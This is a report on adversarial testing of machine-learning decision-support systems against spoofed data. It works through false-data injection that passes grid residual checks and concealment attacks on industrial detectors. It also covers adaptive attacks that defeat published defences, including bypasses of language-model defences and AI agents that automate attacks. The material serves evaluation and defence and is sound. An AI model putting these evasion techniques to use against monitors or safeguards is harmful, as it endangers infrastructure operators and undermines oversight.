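# Adversarial Testing of Machine-Learning Decision Support Against Spoofed Data

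## Decision support, spoofed data and adversarial tests

Decision-support systems turn data into estimates, alarms or recommendations that people use to make decisions. Grid operators, airlines and armed forces use them because readings arrive faster than staff can sort them by hand. Many of these systems now contain machine-learning models, which derive their rules from examples instead of taking them from an engineer. An adversary who cannot access the software may still be able to falsify the data it relies on. In adversarial testing, testers attack a system under agreed conditions to find out how it behaves when someone tries this, though specialists disagree about how much a good result proves.

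The control room of an electricity grid is a civilian example. Meters at substations measure voltages and power flows and send the readings to a control centre, where a program called the state estimator calculates which condition of the whole network best fits them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that staff use this estimate to work out what could fail next and how they would respond. For instance, they may raise the output of one generator so that the grid keeps running if another breaks down.

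Maven Smart System is the US Defense Department's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. The installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the forces available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike.

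Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that the literature has no single clean definition of such military systems, and list six functions. The software takes in all kinds of data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base and connects directly to existing systems. Their list is broader than the definition above because it includes some of what happens after the person has decided.

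In the grid example, physical laws relate the readings to one another, so a false reading will often be inconsistent with nearby ones. No equation links a drone video to an intelligence report, so tests of the other example can't rely on that kind of inconsistency.

### From the scene to the screen

Data passes from a physical scene to a sensor, over a network, into a model and on to a person. An attacker can falsify it at any of these points.

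Some attacks change the scene itself. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study for the US Air Force, lists camouflage, concealment and deception, and cites a demonstration in which a classifier labelled an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Such an attacker doesn't need to break into the camera or the network, because the image accurately shows an object that has been altered.

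An attacker can spoof data at the sensor by supplying a false signal or tampering with the instrument. Satellite navigation is a common target. GPS signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out, and a receiver that locks on to the stronger signal computes a false position. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that when this happens to an airliner, its position on the cockpit map jumps by miles, its clocks go wrong, and the ground-proximity system may issue a "pull up" warning even though the aircraft is at a safe altitude. One researcher who tracks these incidents told Hunt that GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day.

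In industrial plants, an attacker can falsify readings after they leave the sensors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies water systems in which sensors report to small industrial computers, which run the pumps and valves and pass the readings to a central supervisory system. A detector looks for signs of attack in the readings collected there. Much of the equipment is decades old and supports neither authentication nor encryption, so an intruder on the network can watch the traffic and substitute values. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged nuclear centrifuges by altering their speed, sent false sensor readings to hide the sabotage.

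An intruder can also reach the machine that stores the readings or runs the model, or alter the model's output on its way to the screen. The person may then get a false picture even if every reading is genuine. The National Academies consider ordinary cyber intrusion the most likely route into an AI-enabled system, and call strong cyber defence the first protection against most attacks. That protection is limited, because a digital signature on a reading shows which sensor sent it and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the sensor measured a genuine signal.

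### What counts as spoofing

Spoofing means deliberately feeding a deployed system false data that looks genuine. A US Federal Aviation Administration guide for pilots, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), distinguishes it from jamming. Jamming stops a receiver from picking up satellite signals, whereas spoofing imitates them, so the receiver keeps working but gives a wrong position or time, sometimes after a delay, and the effects can outlast the transmission. The airliners in Hunt's report are mostly bystanders, because the militaries that transmit the signals are usually aiming at drones and missiles, but the signals are still deliberately false and the crews have to deal with them.

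Poisoning is the corruption of a model's training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places it in the training stage and uses the term evasion for the manipulation of inputs after deployment. Evasion is the nearest equivalent of spoofing in the machine-learning literature. A spoofed reading spoils the estimates that rely on it, while a poisoned example changes the model itself and may affect outputs long after the attack. Some attacks combine poisoning and evasion. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the deployed model to trigger an error.

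Retraining blurs the boundary between spoofing and poisoning. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, treats that traffic as part of what an attacker can reach, because the firewall later trains on it. Sources also use the terms differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of "poisoned" sensor data arriving during operations, which this report calls spoofed data.

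Sensors also fail by accident. A broken meter may give wildly wrong numbers, but nobody has chosen the error to get past a check. Power engineers have methods for finding bad measurements, including groups of correlated errors, but Liu and colleagues showed that these methods can miss malicious readings.

Natural change, which specialists call distribution shift, can also make a model less accurate. Dirt builds up on a lens, a landscape changes between satellite passes, or a supplier updates a sensor's software, and a model trained on older data slowly gets worse. The National Academies give the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather. A monitor that flags unusual inputs can help with this kind of drift, because the new data are accurate but differ from the training data. It helps little against a careful attacker, whose false data closely resemble what the model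 was trained on.

### Three meters

A toy example shows how false data can pass inspection. Suppose an operator measures two quantities, x1 and x2, with three meters that read x1, x2 and their sum. The true readings are 3, 2 and 5. Because the third meter is redundant, the operator can run a consistency check, which tests whether readings agree with one another or with a model of the physical process.

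The software uses least squares (the smallest total of squared gaps) to find the values of x1 and x2 that best fit all three readings. It then computes the residual, the gap between the readings received and those its estimate implies. An alarm sounds if the residual is above 0.5.

| Case | Readings | Estimate of x1, x2 | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2 | 0 | No |
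| False first reading | 4, 2, 5 | 3.67, 1.67 | 0.58 | Yes |
| False first and third readings | 4, 2, 6 | 4, 2 | 0 | No |

If an attacker changes only the first reading, to 4, the readings contradict each other, because 4 and 2 do not add up to 5. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly, giving estimated readings of 3.67, 1.67 and 5.33. Each differs from the reported value by a third of a unit, so the overall residual is √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58. This sets off the alarm, but the operator cannot tell which meter to distrust, since all three gaps are the same size.

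If an attacker reports 4, 2and 6, the readings are consistent with each other, so the residual is zero, as it was with honest readings. Adjusting the threshold therefore doesn't help detect the attack, even though the estimate of x1 is wrong by one unit.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) put this in general form in the earlier version of their paper. Write x for the unknown quantities, z for the readings and e for the meters' ordinary errors. Then

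z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix with one row per meter, recording how that meter's reading depends on the unknowns. For the three meters the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The estimate, x̂, is the weighted least-squares fit

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The check raises an alarm when ‖z − Hx̂‖, the length of the residual, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ by the rate of false alarms they are prepared to accept. If the errors in the three-meter example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm a little less than one time in twenty.

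Now let the attacker add a list of falsifications, a, to the readings. Suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, so the estimate moves by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the honest readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. The report of 4, 2, 6 is the case c = (1, 0), which gives a = (1, 0, 1).

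In simulations on a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who wanted to put a chosen error into one state variable usually had to compromise only ten meters. They acknowledged that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which companies guard closely and which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and must be able to alter the right meters or their data. The proof also relies on a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The theorem therefore identifies a class of false data that the residual check cannot detect, but it does not establish how often a real attacker could inject such data.

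H comes from engineering drawings and involves no machine learning, but the same logic applies to detectors that use it. The detectors that Erba and colleagues attacked learn from records of normal operation how a water system's readings relate to one another. They use those relationships to reconstruct each new set of readings and flag it if the reconstruction error, which is a kind of residual, is large. The attacker has to search for false readings that the detector can reconstruct well, because no simple formula gives them.

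### Goal, knowledge and power

Whether an attack counts as possible depends on the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, and power to read or change data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, gives the standard account. The attacker may want to get something past the system, make the system useless to legitimate users, or extract private information from it. The attacker may also seek a particular error or any error, in one chosen case or in any case. For example, getting a control room to accept 4 instead of 3 for x1 is a particular error in a chosen case.

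Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four components, (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the feature set (the quantities the model takes as input), f is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises during training, and w is the set of parameters that training produced. A hat over a letter marks partial knowledge or a substitute. An attacker without the real training data may collect similar data, D̂, train a stand-in model on it, and develop attacks on the stand-in in the hope that they transfer to the real one.

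A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's four components: the training data, the features, the type of algorithm and the parameters. A black-box attacker has full knowledge of none of them. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and typically know the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something, although papers sometimes claim otherwise. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes pixels, and anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli therefore keep the letters for all four components in their notation for the black-box case, and put a hat on each to mark partial knowledge.

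Attackers with the same label can differ in what they know and what they can do. In much of the literature, a black-box attacker can send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Erba and colleagues rule this out for a water plant because each probe might set off the alarm. Their black-box attacker knows little more about the defence than that it uses deep learning, while their white-box attacker knows even the alarm threshold. They also distinguish the sensors an attacker can read from those it can write to, which the four letters alone do not record. An alternative scheme from Suciu and colleagues, which *WAPP* cites beside Biggio and Roli's, covers features, algorithm, instances and leverage, where leverage is what the attacker can alter.

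The scheme shows how little knowledge the successful attack on the three meters requires. There is no training data. X is the list of quantities on the meters, f is least squares with a residual check, and w comprises H, the weights and the threshold of 0.5. To report 4, 2, 6, the attacker needs to know that the third meter reads the sum of the other two. The attacker doesn't need the weights or the threshold because the residual does not change, though an attacker who had H wrong would leave some trace. The attacker must also change two meters, and protecting meters prevents some falsifications.

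### Four kinds of test

In a test, the red team plays the attacker, and the tester evaluates the system and reports how well it withstands attack. Tests differ in which factors can vary.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Static test, or benchmark | The system under test | A set of attacks, chosen in advance |
| Adaptive attack | The attack, revised after each failure | The defence, the permitted changes, the budget |
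| Red-team exercise | The method and the point of entry | The objective, the rules of engagement, the time |
| Operational test | Weather, workload, equipment, the users' behaviour | The system's version and, usually, a few attack scenarios |

Suppose the makers of the three-meter monitor commission all four tests. For the static test, the tester prepares 300 falsifications, each shifting one reading by between one and five units. Changing a single reading by d always leaves a residual of d divided by the square root of three, so all 300 set off the alarm. Recall, the share of real attacks that a detector flags, is 100 per cent. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal as judged by the scorer, is zero. Both figures are correct, and the same test could be run on a rival monitor for a fair comparison.

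An adaptive attacker designs an attack against a particular defence and keeps revising it until it works or the budget runs out. With the matrix H, this takes a minute by hand, and the result is 4, 2, 6. NIST counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack in which the tester states what the attacker knows about the defences.

A red team told to make the control room accept a false x1 might edit the stored copy of H or the display instead of tampering with a meter. The National Academies want red teams to discover such routes and their likely effects, and formal testers to then check the system against those findings, as far as those threats are detectable. An operational test, in which real staff use the monitor during a working shift with drifting meters and phone interruptions, can show whether anyone acts on the alarm. Because operational tests are expensive, they can include only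 a small number of attacks.

The categories overlap in practice, since a red team may mount adaptive attacks and an operational test may include a red team. The distinction between fixed and fitted attacks still matters. Replay, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back during the sabotage, was considered a very strong attack on industrial plants. Erba and colleagues found that it raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95 per cent of the readings, because the replayed values no longer matched the live ones. Attacks that preserved the correlations between sensors were better at avoiding detection, and the attacker needed to control far fewer readings. A tester who had used only replay would have thought the detectors much safer than they were.

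Adding more attacks to the list does not by itself fix this. If a tester falsifies the readings of all three meters at random, by up to five units either way, about 87 per cent of the attempts set off the alarm, and this figure stabilises as the sample grows. Yet the same monitor catches none of the attempts by an attacker who uses only falsifications of the form Hc.

Machine learning and ordinary performance testing both assume that the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call this assumption stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. When it holds, results on a sample of cases support conclusions about cases outside the sample. An attacker deliberately violates it by choosing inputs because the system handles them badly. Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating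 attacks before deployment, but concede that this leaves out whatever is unknown or changing about the adversary. Mathematical proof cannot simply replace testing either, because according to NIST the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that modern cryptography often relies on.

Suppose a threat model permits a set of falsifications, and a tester has tried some of them and recorded the system's output and the user's decision for each. What can we infer from those results about the rest of the set?

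## The case for assuming the attacker knows the whole system

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Anish Athalye and their co-authors argue that testing a system on some falsifications reveals little about how it will handle others, unless the tester knew the whole system and was looking for the worst falsification. Since 2018 they have repeatedly attacked published defences, which are changes or additions to a model meant to help it withstand manipulated inputs. They want testers to have the code, the trained parameters and the alarm thresholds, and to design attacks around them.

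The idea comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later phrased this as "the enemy knows the system". Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender can still rely on a secret, but it should be something small that the defender can change.

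*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for testers, applies the principle to machine learning and sets two conditions for keeping something secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to work it out. Random numbers generated anew for each input are acceptable, provided testers assume the attacker knows how the system generates them. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. The matrix H in the three-meter example fails the first, because an operator whose drawings have leaked can't replace it without changing the network or the meters.

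### The worst permitted falsification

An ordinary accuracy test measures how a system does on average. Carlini and his co-authors want to know how it does when an attacker chooses the input. With readings in place of images, the guide's formula for this is

R(f) = E[ max L(f(z′), y) ], where the maximum is over all z′ in A(z)

Here f stands for the whole trained system, z for a set of honest readings and y for the correct output. A(z) contains every false version of z that the threat model permits. The loss L measures how bad the system's output is. For each z the attacker picks the false version with the highest loss, and E averages those losses over the situations the system normally meets.

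Testers can rarely compute the worst-case loss, because A(z) contains too many falsifications to try. Instead, they search for a harmful one and measure its loss. Because that falsification belongs to A(z), its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which may be much higher.

Suppose the threat model lets an attacker change any two of the three meters by up to five units each. The loss is the error in x1, or zero if the alarm sounds. The static test of 300 falsifications, each moving one reading by at least a unit, gives a loss of zero. A second tester tries smaller shifts and finds that the first meter can be off by just under 0.87 units without an alarm, which moves the estimate of x1 by about 0.58. A third tester, who knows H, replaces the true readings of 3, 2 and 5 with 8, 2 and 10. The residual is zero and the error is five units, which is the true maximum. All three figures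 are valid lower bounds on the maximum loss, but the first two testers cannot tell from their own results how far below it their figures are.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's measured performance under a particular attack and its true worst-case performance. A random sample can make accuracy look too high or too low, but an attack that misses harmful inputs always makes the system look safer than it is. A good score may therefore mean that few harmful inputs exist, or that many exist and the attack missed them. In one of the paper's tests, an image classifier that cleaned its inputs before labelling them fell from 75 per cent accuracy to zero under a stronger attack.

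Random trials are a poor substitute for a deliberate search for failures. In the 2019 guide's example, a system fails once in a billion cases, and a million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who finds a failing case can use it in every attack.

### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe how they attacked thirteen defences, from the first reading of each paper to the final attack. Nearly all the defences protect image classifiers against small pixel changes. The method would be much the same for a monitor of sensor readings.

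The tester first reads the paper and the code to find out what assumption the defence relies on. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed. Its designers assumed that noise would change the scores more for a manipulated image than for an unaltered one, and reported that the detector caught 71 per cent of attacks. Tramèr's team noticed that the standard attacks had two faults that made them easier to detect. Some stopped just over the border between two classes, where a little noise could push the image back across, and others made the classifier abnormally confident. The team reasoned that an attack that avoided both faults would probably evade the detector.

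Next the tester writes an objective, a formula that scores each candidate input by how well it serves the attacker. The objective has to cover every component of the defence. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, warns that a detector can look effective against attacks on the classifier alone but fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. For the noise detector, the team searched for images whose internal scores matched those of an honest image from another class. The detector caught 17 per cent of these images, but none of those the team found when the objective also included the noise.

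An attack's objective can cover every component of a defence and still be wrong. Another defence had a separate detector for each class of image, and its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool every detector except the one for the true class. An attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class the classifier predicts. When Tramèr's team corrected the attack, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

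Then comes the search. The usual method is to calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a tiny change to the input would raise the objective fastest, and take a small step that way. If the step leaves the permitted set, the program moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this many times. Results depend heavily on how patiently the tester does it, as one of the thirteen defences shows. The designers had used ten steps and reported 48 per cent accuracy under attack. Tramèr's team left the model alone and improved the search:

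| Change to the search | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
| A different search, working back from a heavily altered image | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that search | 0% |

Running the search for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who stopped there would have had some reason to report 10 per cent.

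For this reason the tester also checks the attack itself. An attack that is allowed to make bigger changes should do more damage, and one with no limit should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the input altogether. Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. Finally, the tester tries a different kind of search, such as one that uses the model's outputs but not its gradient. It should do worse than a search with full access, and if it does better, something is wrong with the full-access search. According to the 2019 guide, a useless defence could pass every check on its list, so testers still have to think about the particular defence they are testing.

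One of the thirteen defences was a consistency check, which makes it the closest of them to a grid monitor. It protected speech recognition by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks on it. Tramèr and his co-authors wrote an objective that pushed both transcripts towards the same false sentence, and their attack fooled the recogniser and the check every time. It typically had to change the waveform by up to 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 when there was no check.

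### Defences that hide the gradient

A search that follows the gradient will fail if the gradient is missing or misleading, even when harmful inputs are plentiful. Suppose the three-meter monitor first rounded each reading to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a reading would then usually have no effect on the estimate, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. A program that relied on the gradient would find no attack, even though the false report of 4, 2 and 6 would still work.

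Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways defences produce this effect. Some include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others make random choices while they run, so a gradient calculated for one choice is wrong for the next. A third group passes the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

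An attacker can get around each of these. They can run the rounding step as normal but use a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient. If the system makes random choices, they can average over many of them. If the computation is very long, they can often restate the problem so that the search avoids the troublesome stages.

Athalye's team tested a defence that converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on manipulated images until it labels them correctly, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye's team reduced that accuracy to 30 per cent by using a smooth approximation of the conversion. Adversarial training alone scored 47 per cent in their tests, so adding the conversion had made the model easier to attack. The designers had trained the model against a weak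 attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

Athalye and his co-authors also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that random guessing finds harmful inputs that the gradient search missed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases.

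### Re-tests of published defences

Much of the support for this view comes from its advocates' re-tests of other people's defences. Athalye's team re-tested every defence from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed it could withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as their designers claimed, but the claims were modest. One model still labelled 47 per cent of images correctly under attack, and the other labelled 15 per cent correctly against smaller changes.

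By 2020 most designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but Tramèr's team still got past all thirteen defences they examined. The team chose these to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general. Not every defence collapsed, as one version of the defence with a detector for each class kept 37 per cent accuracy, down from a reported 55.

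A broader survey by Croce and Hein in 2020 found smaller errors in published accuracy figures. They ran a standard set of automated attacks on 49 defences and, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases, and more than thirty in eight of those. Most of the published figures were therefore too high by ten points or less, at least against attacks not tailored to the defence.

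Newer systems have had similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts against most of these defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority of the 12.

It is no longer safe to assume that strong attacks need expert labour, as they did in 2020, when Tramèr's team wrote that nobody could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real implementations of image defences, and the best agent succeeded 21 per cent of the time. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models, and proposed such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence.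 Testers can now run more thorough attacks, and so can anyone else with access to the same agents.

None of these re-tests involved a power grid or a water plant. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values, and the attacker in these studies could change all of them slightly. A spoofer may control only a few meters, and physical laws link those meters' readings to the rest. The re-tests are good evidence that designers overestimate their own defences, but weaker evidence about how often a well-designed sensor monitor would fail.

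### Does the assumption give the attacker too much?

Critics object that a real spoofer rarely knows the model's parameters or can alter data nearly as freely as these tests allow. Grid companies guard their network configurations, and an intruder in a water plant may set off an alarm just by experimenting. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which someone would carry it out. The next section, on attacks feasible in the field, develops this objection.

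Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the system, but it doesn't cover what the attacker can change. In the three-meter example, an attacker who knows H, the weights and the threshold but can reach only one meter can't shift x1 by more than about 0.58 units without setting off the alarm. The 2019 guide agrees that a threat model for a security system should describe some real adversary. It calls the usual threat model for images, in which the attacker may change every pixel slightly, "highly limited", but defends it as a well-defined exercise and argues that a classifier that fails it would almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

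One reason to assume that an attacker knows the whole system is that secrets leak. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer from each of two commercial OpenAI models for under $20, using only the access that any paying customer has. One layer is a small part of a model, and a control room doesn't sell access to its monitor. But staff and suppliers know how the monitor works, and the operator may not find out if one of them passes that information on.

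The other reply is that a strong result under this assumption makes it unnecessary to guess what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that one with partial knowledge can, so a system that withstands every permitted attack by a fully informed adversary also withstands a less informed one. The reverse isn't true. A test can't fully guarantee this, since it gives only a lower bound on the loss, but an operator whose system had survived a determined white-box attack wouldn't need to worry much about leaked drawings.

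This second reply is useful only if some system passes, and so far hardly any do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, say in *Position* (2025) that after a decade of work even robustness to small changes in an image remains largely unsolved. An operator may therefore have to choose between several monitors that all fail against a fully informed attacker, though one of them might still stop most of the people likely to attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined nine defences to see whether those that fail a white-box test still help against a weaker adversary, and noted that earlier studies had left this question open.

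Rando and his co-authors accept that layers of filters and some secrecy have protected users of language models in practice. They worry that the same measures keep outsiders from testing a system properly, so nobody knows how much of the protection would survive a serious attack. They think there may be real progress against typical attacks, but they see barely any against the worst ones.

A defence can also make a system less accurate on honest data. The 2019 guide notes that if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any such loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit of the defence. To judge this, an operator needs to know how often attacks will happen and what the attackers will be able to do. The worst-case loss does not provide this information. For the three-meter monitor, it is five units whether someone able to falsify two meters attacks every week or never.

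## The case for testing the attacks an adversary can carry out

Some analysts ask who would attack a monitor, and how, before working out how badly it could fail. An attacker in the field has to get close to a sensor or into a network, often has only one chance before somebody notices, and may never learn whether the attack worked. An attacker who could succeed with jamming or a plywood decoy has little reason to try anything more sophisticated. Because testers have limited budgets, these analysts think the money should go to testing attacks that somebody could carry out and would want to.

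*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the think tank RAND, makes this case for the US military. It concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to defence systems than academic research implies. The researchers recommend starting a threat assessment with whether the adversary wants to interfere with the mission at all, then establishing what the adversary could plausibly do to the system's outputs, what that would cost, and how the defender could respond.

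*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) asks similar questions about published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. In some of them, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, which showed that the attack was possible but left it unclear who else would attempt it.

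### A Jeep, a drone and a printed patch

The RAND team imagined one side using AI to search aerial video, radar images and intercepted speech for a valuable vehicle, while the other tried to hide it. They assumed the hiding side could not get into the searcher's network, so it had to change the scene or the signal.

For the video, they designed colourful patches to stop three object detectors from finding a Jeep. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detectors, as a worst-case tester would. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. They then fixed printed patches to a real Jeep, drove it around high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At low altitude, the patches sometimes confused the detectors, for instance by making one Jeep look like two objects. The patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the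 camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A military drone films from much further away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, so it could not hide anything that moves. They add that even if a patch worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the vehicle would be detected about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. That figure assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

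This was a small trial, with one vehicle at one site. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert scenes. But even though the attacker had all the knowledge that could help, an attack that was nearly perfect in digital tests stopped working at the height of a ten-storey building.

In the radar part of the study, the team tested a simple attack by placing simulated foot-wide metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, over vehicles in radar images. The detector's score on a standard measure of precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent, but recovered to 56 per cent after retraining on images with reflectors. A row of unexplained bright spots would also draw human analysts' attention to the vehicle the attacker wants to hide.

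The speech experiment compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. A program that identified speakers from recordings in Mandarin had to cope with four kinds of altered audio:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed, barely audible noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate requires no knowledge of the program, and the team found that a cut of only 10 per cent did significant damage without listeners noticing. A tester who had tried only the computed noise would have missed the two most damaging changes. But the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the computed noise was designed to fool transcription software, and a version aimed at speaker identification might have done better. The computed noise was also the hardest of the four changes to detect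 afterwards, while the crude changes left obvious statistical traces.

One of RAND's results is evidence against this case. When the team attacked a small image classifier with full knowledge of it, they cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8. With their own training data and a wrong guess about the model's design, they still cut it to 18, so keeping those details secret preserved ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary between systems, and that their stand-in model may have been unusually close to the real one because the images were so alike. They still advise the military to protect its models' parameters and training data, since an attacker who lacks them must spend time and money on substitutes.

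The study also did not test two kinds of attack that matter for spoofing: decoys, which make a system detect something that isn't there, and attacks delivered over a network, such as an intruder replacing readings in a water plant. RAND excluded the second kind because it requires a cyberattack, and noted that someone with that much access could also do more destructive things. Its reassuring conclusion therefore applies more to camouflage than to falsified readings.

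### Attackers without gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and his co-authors, states the realist argument in its title. The gradient searches described in the previous section need a copy of the model or a good substitute. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in network traffic, cites Apruzzese's team as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade such a system. Outsiders can't see the deployed model or send it queries. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so many of the changes a gradient search suggests are impossible to make. According to the 2026 paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without access to the model.

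This evidence is incomplete, because an intruder who is never detected leaves no record of their method. An attacker can also get the results of a gradient-based attack without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, measure how the detector responds, keep the best version and repeat. This search needs many more attempts than one guided by a gradient, and it needs feedback, which an attacker is unlikely to get from a control room. But AI agents can now do some of the expert work, so an ordinary criminal may be able to use even a sophisticated method.

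Spoofing is already routine in satellite navigation, where the interference that Hunt described affects hundreds of flights a day. The people transmitting the signals do not need to know anything about the cockpit software, because the format of civilian GPS signals is public. A tester who spent the whole budget on subtle, optimised changes to a cockpit system's inputs, and never tried a crudely false position or time, would miss the spoofing that crews face every day.

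### Published attacks on commercial cars

Researchers have been fooling traffic-sign software with stickers and posters since 2017, mostly in tests on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three published attacks on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All three were meant to hide a sign from the car. The team chose attacks whose inventors had shown that they could transfer from one model to another, and rebuilt each using two stand-in models.

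The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at the site's speed limit of 5 miles an hour. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs; one car could recognise both. The team tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model, car and sign three times.

The attack failed on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on every run in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used an attack that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its inventors' own tests. The published figures therefore overstated the danger to most of these cars and understated it for one, whose maker could not have learned from the papers that its car was the exception.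 Three runs are too few to give a reliable rate for any single combination.

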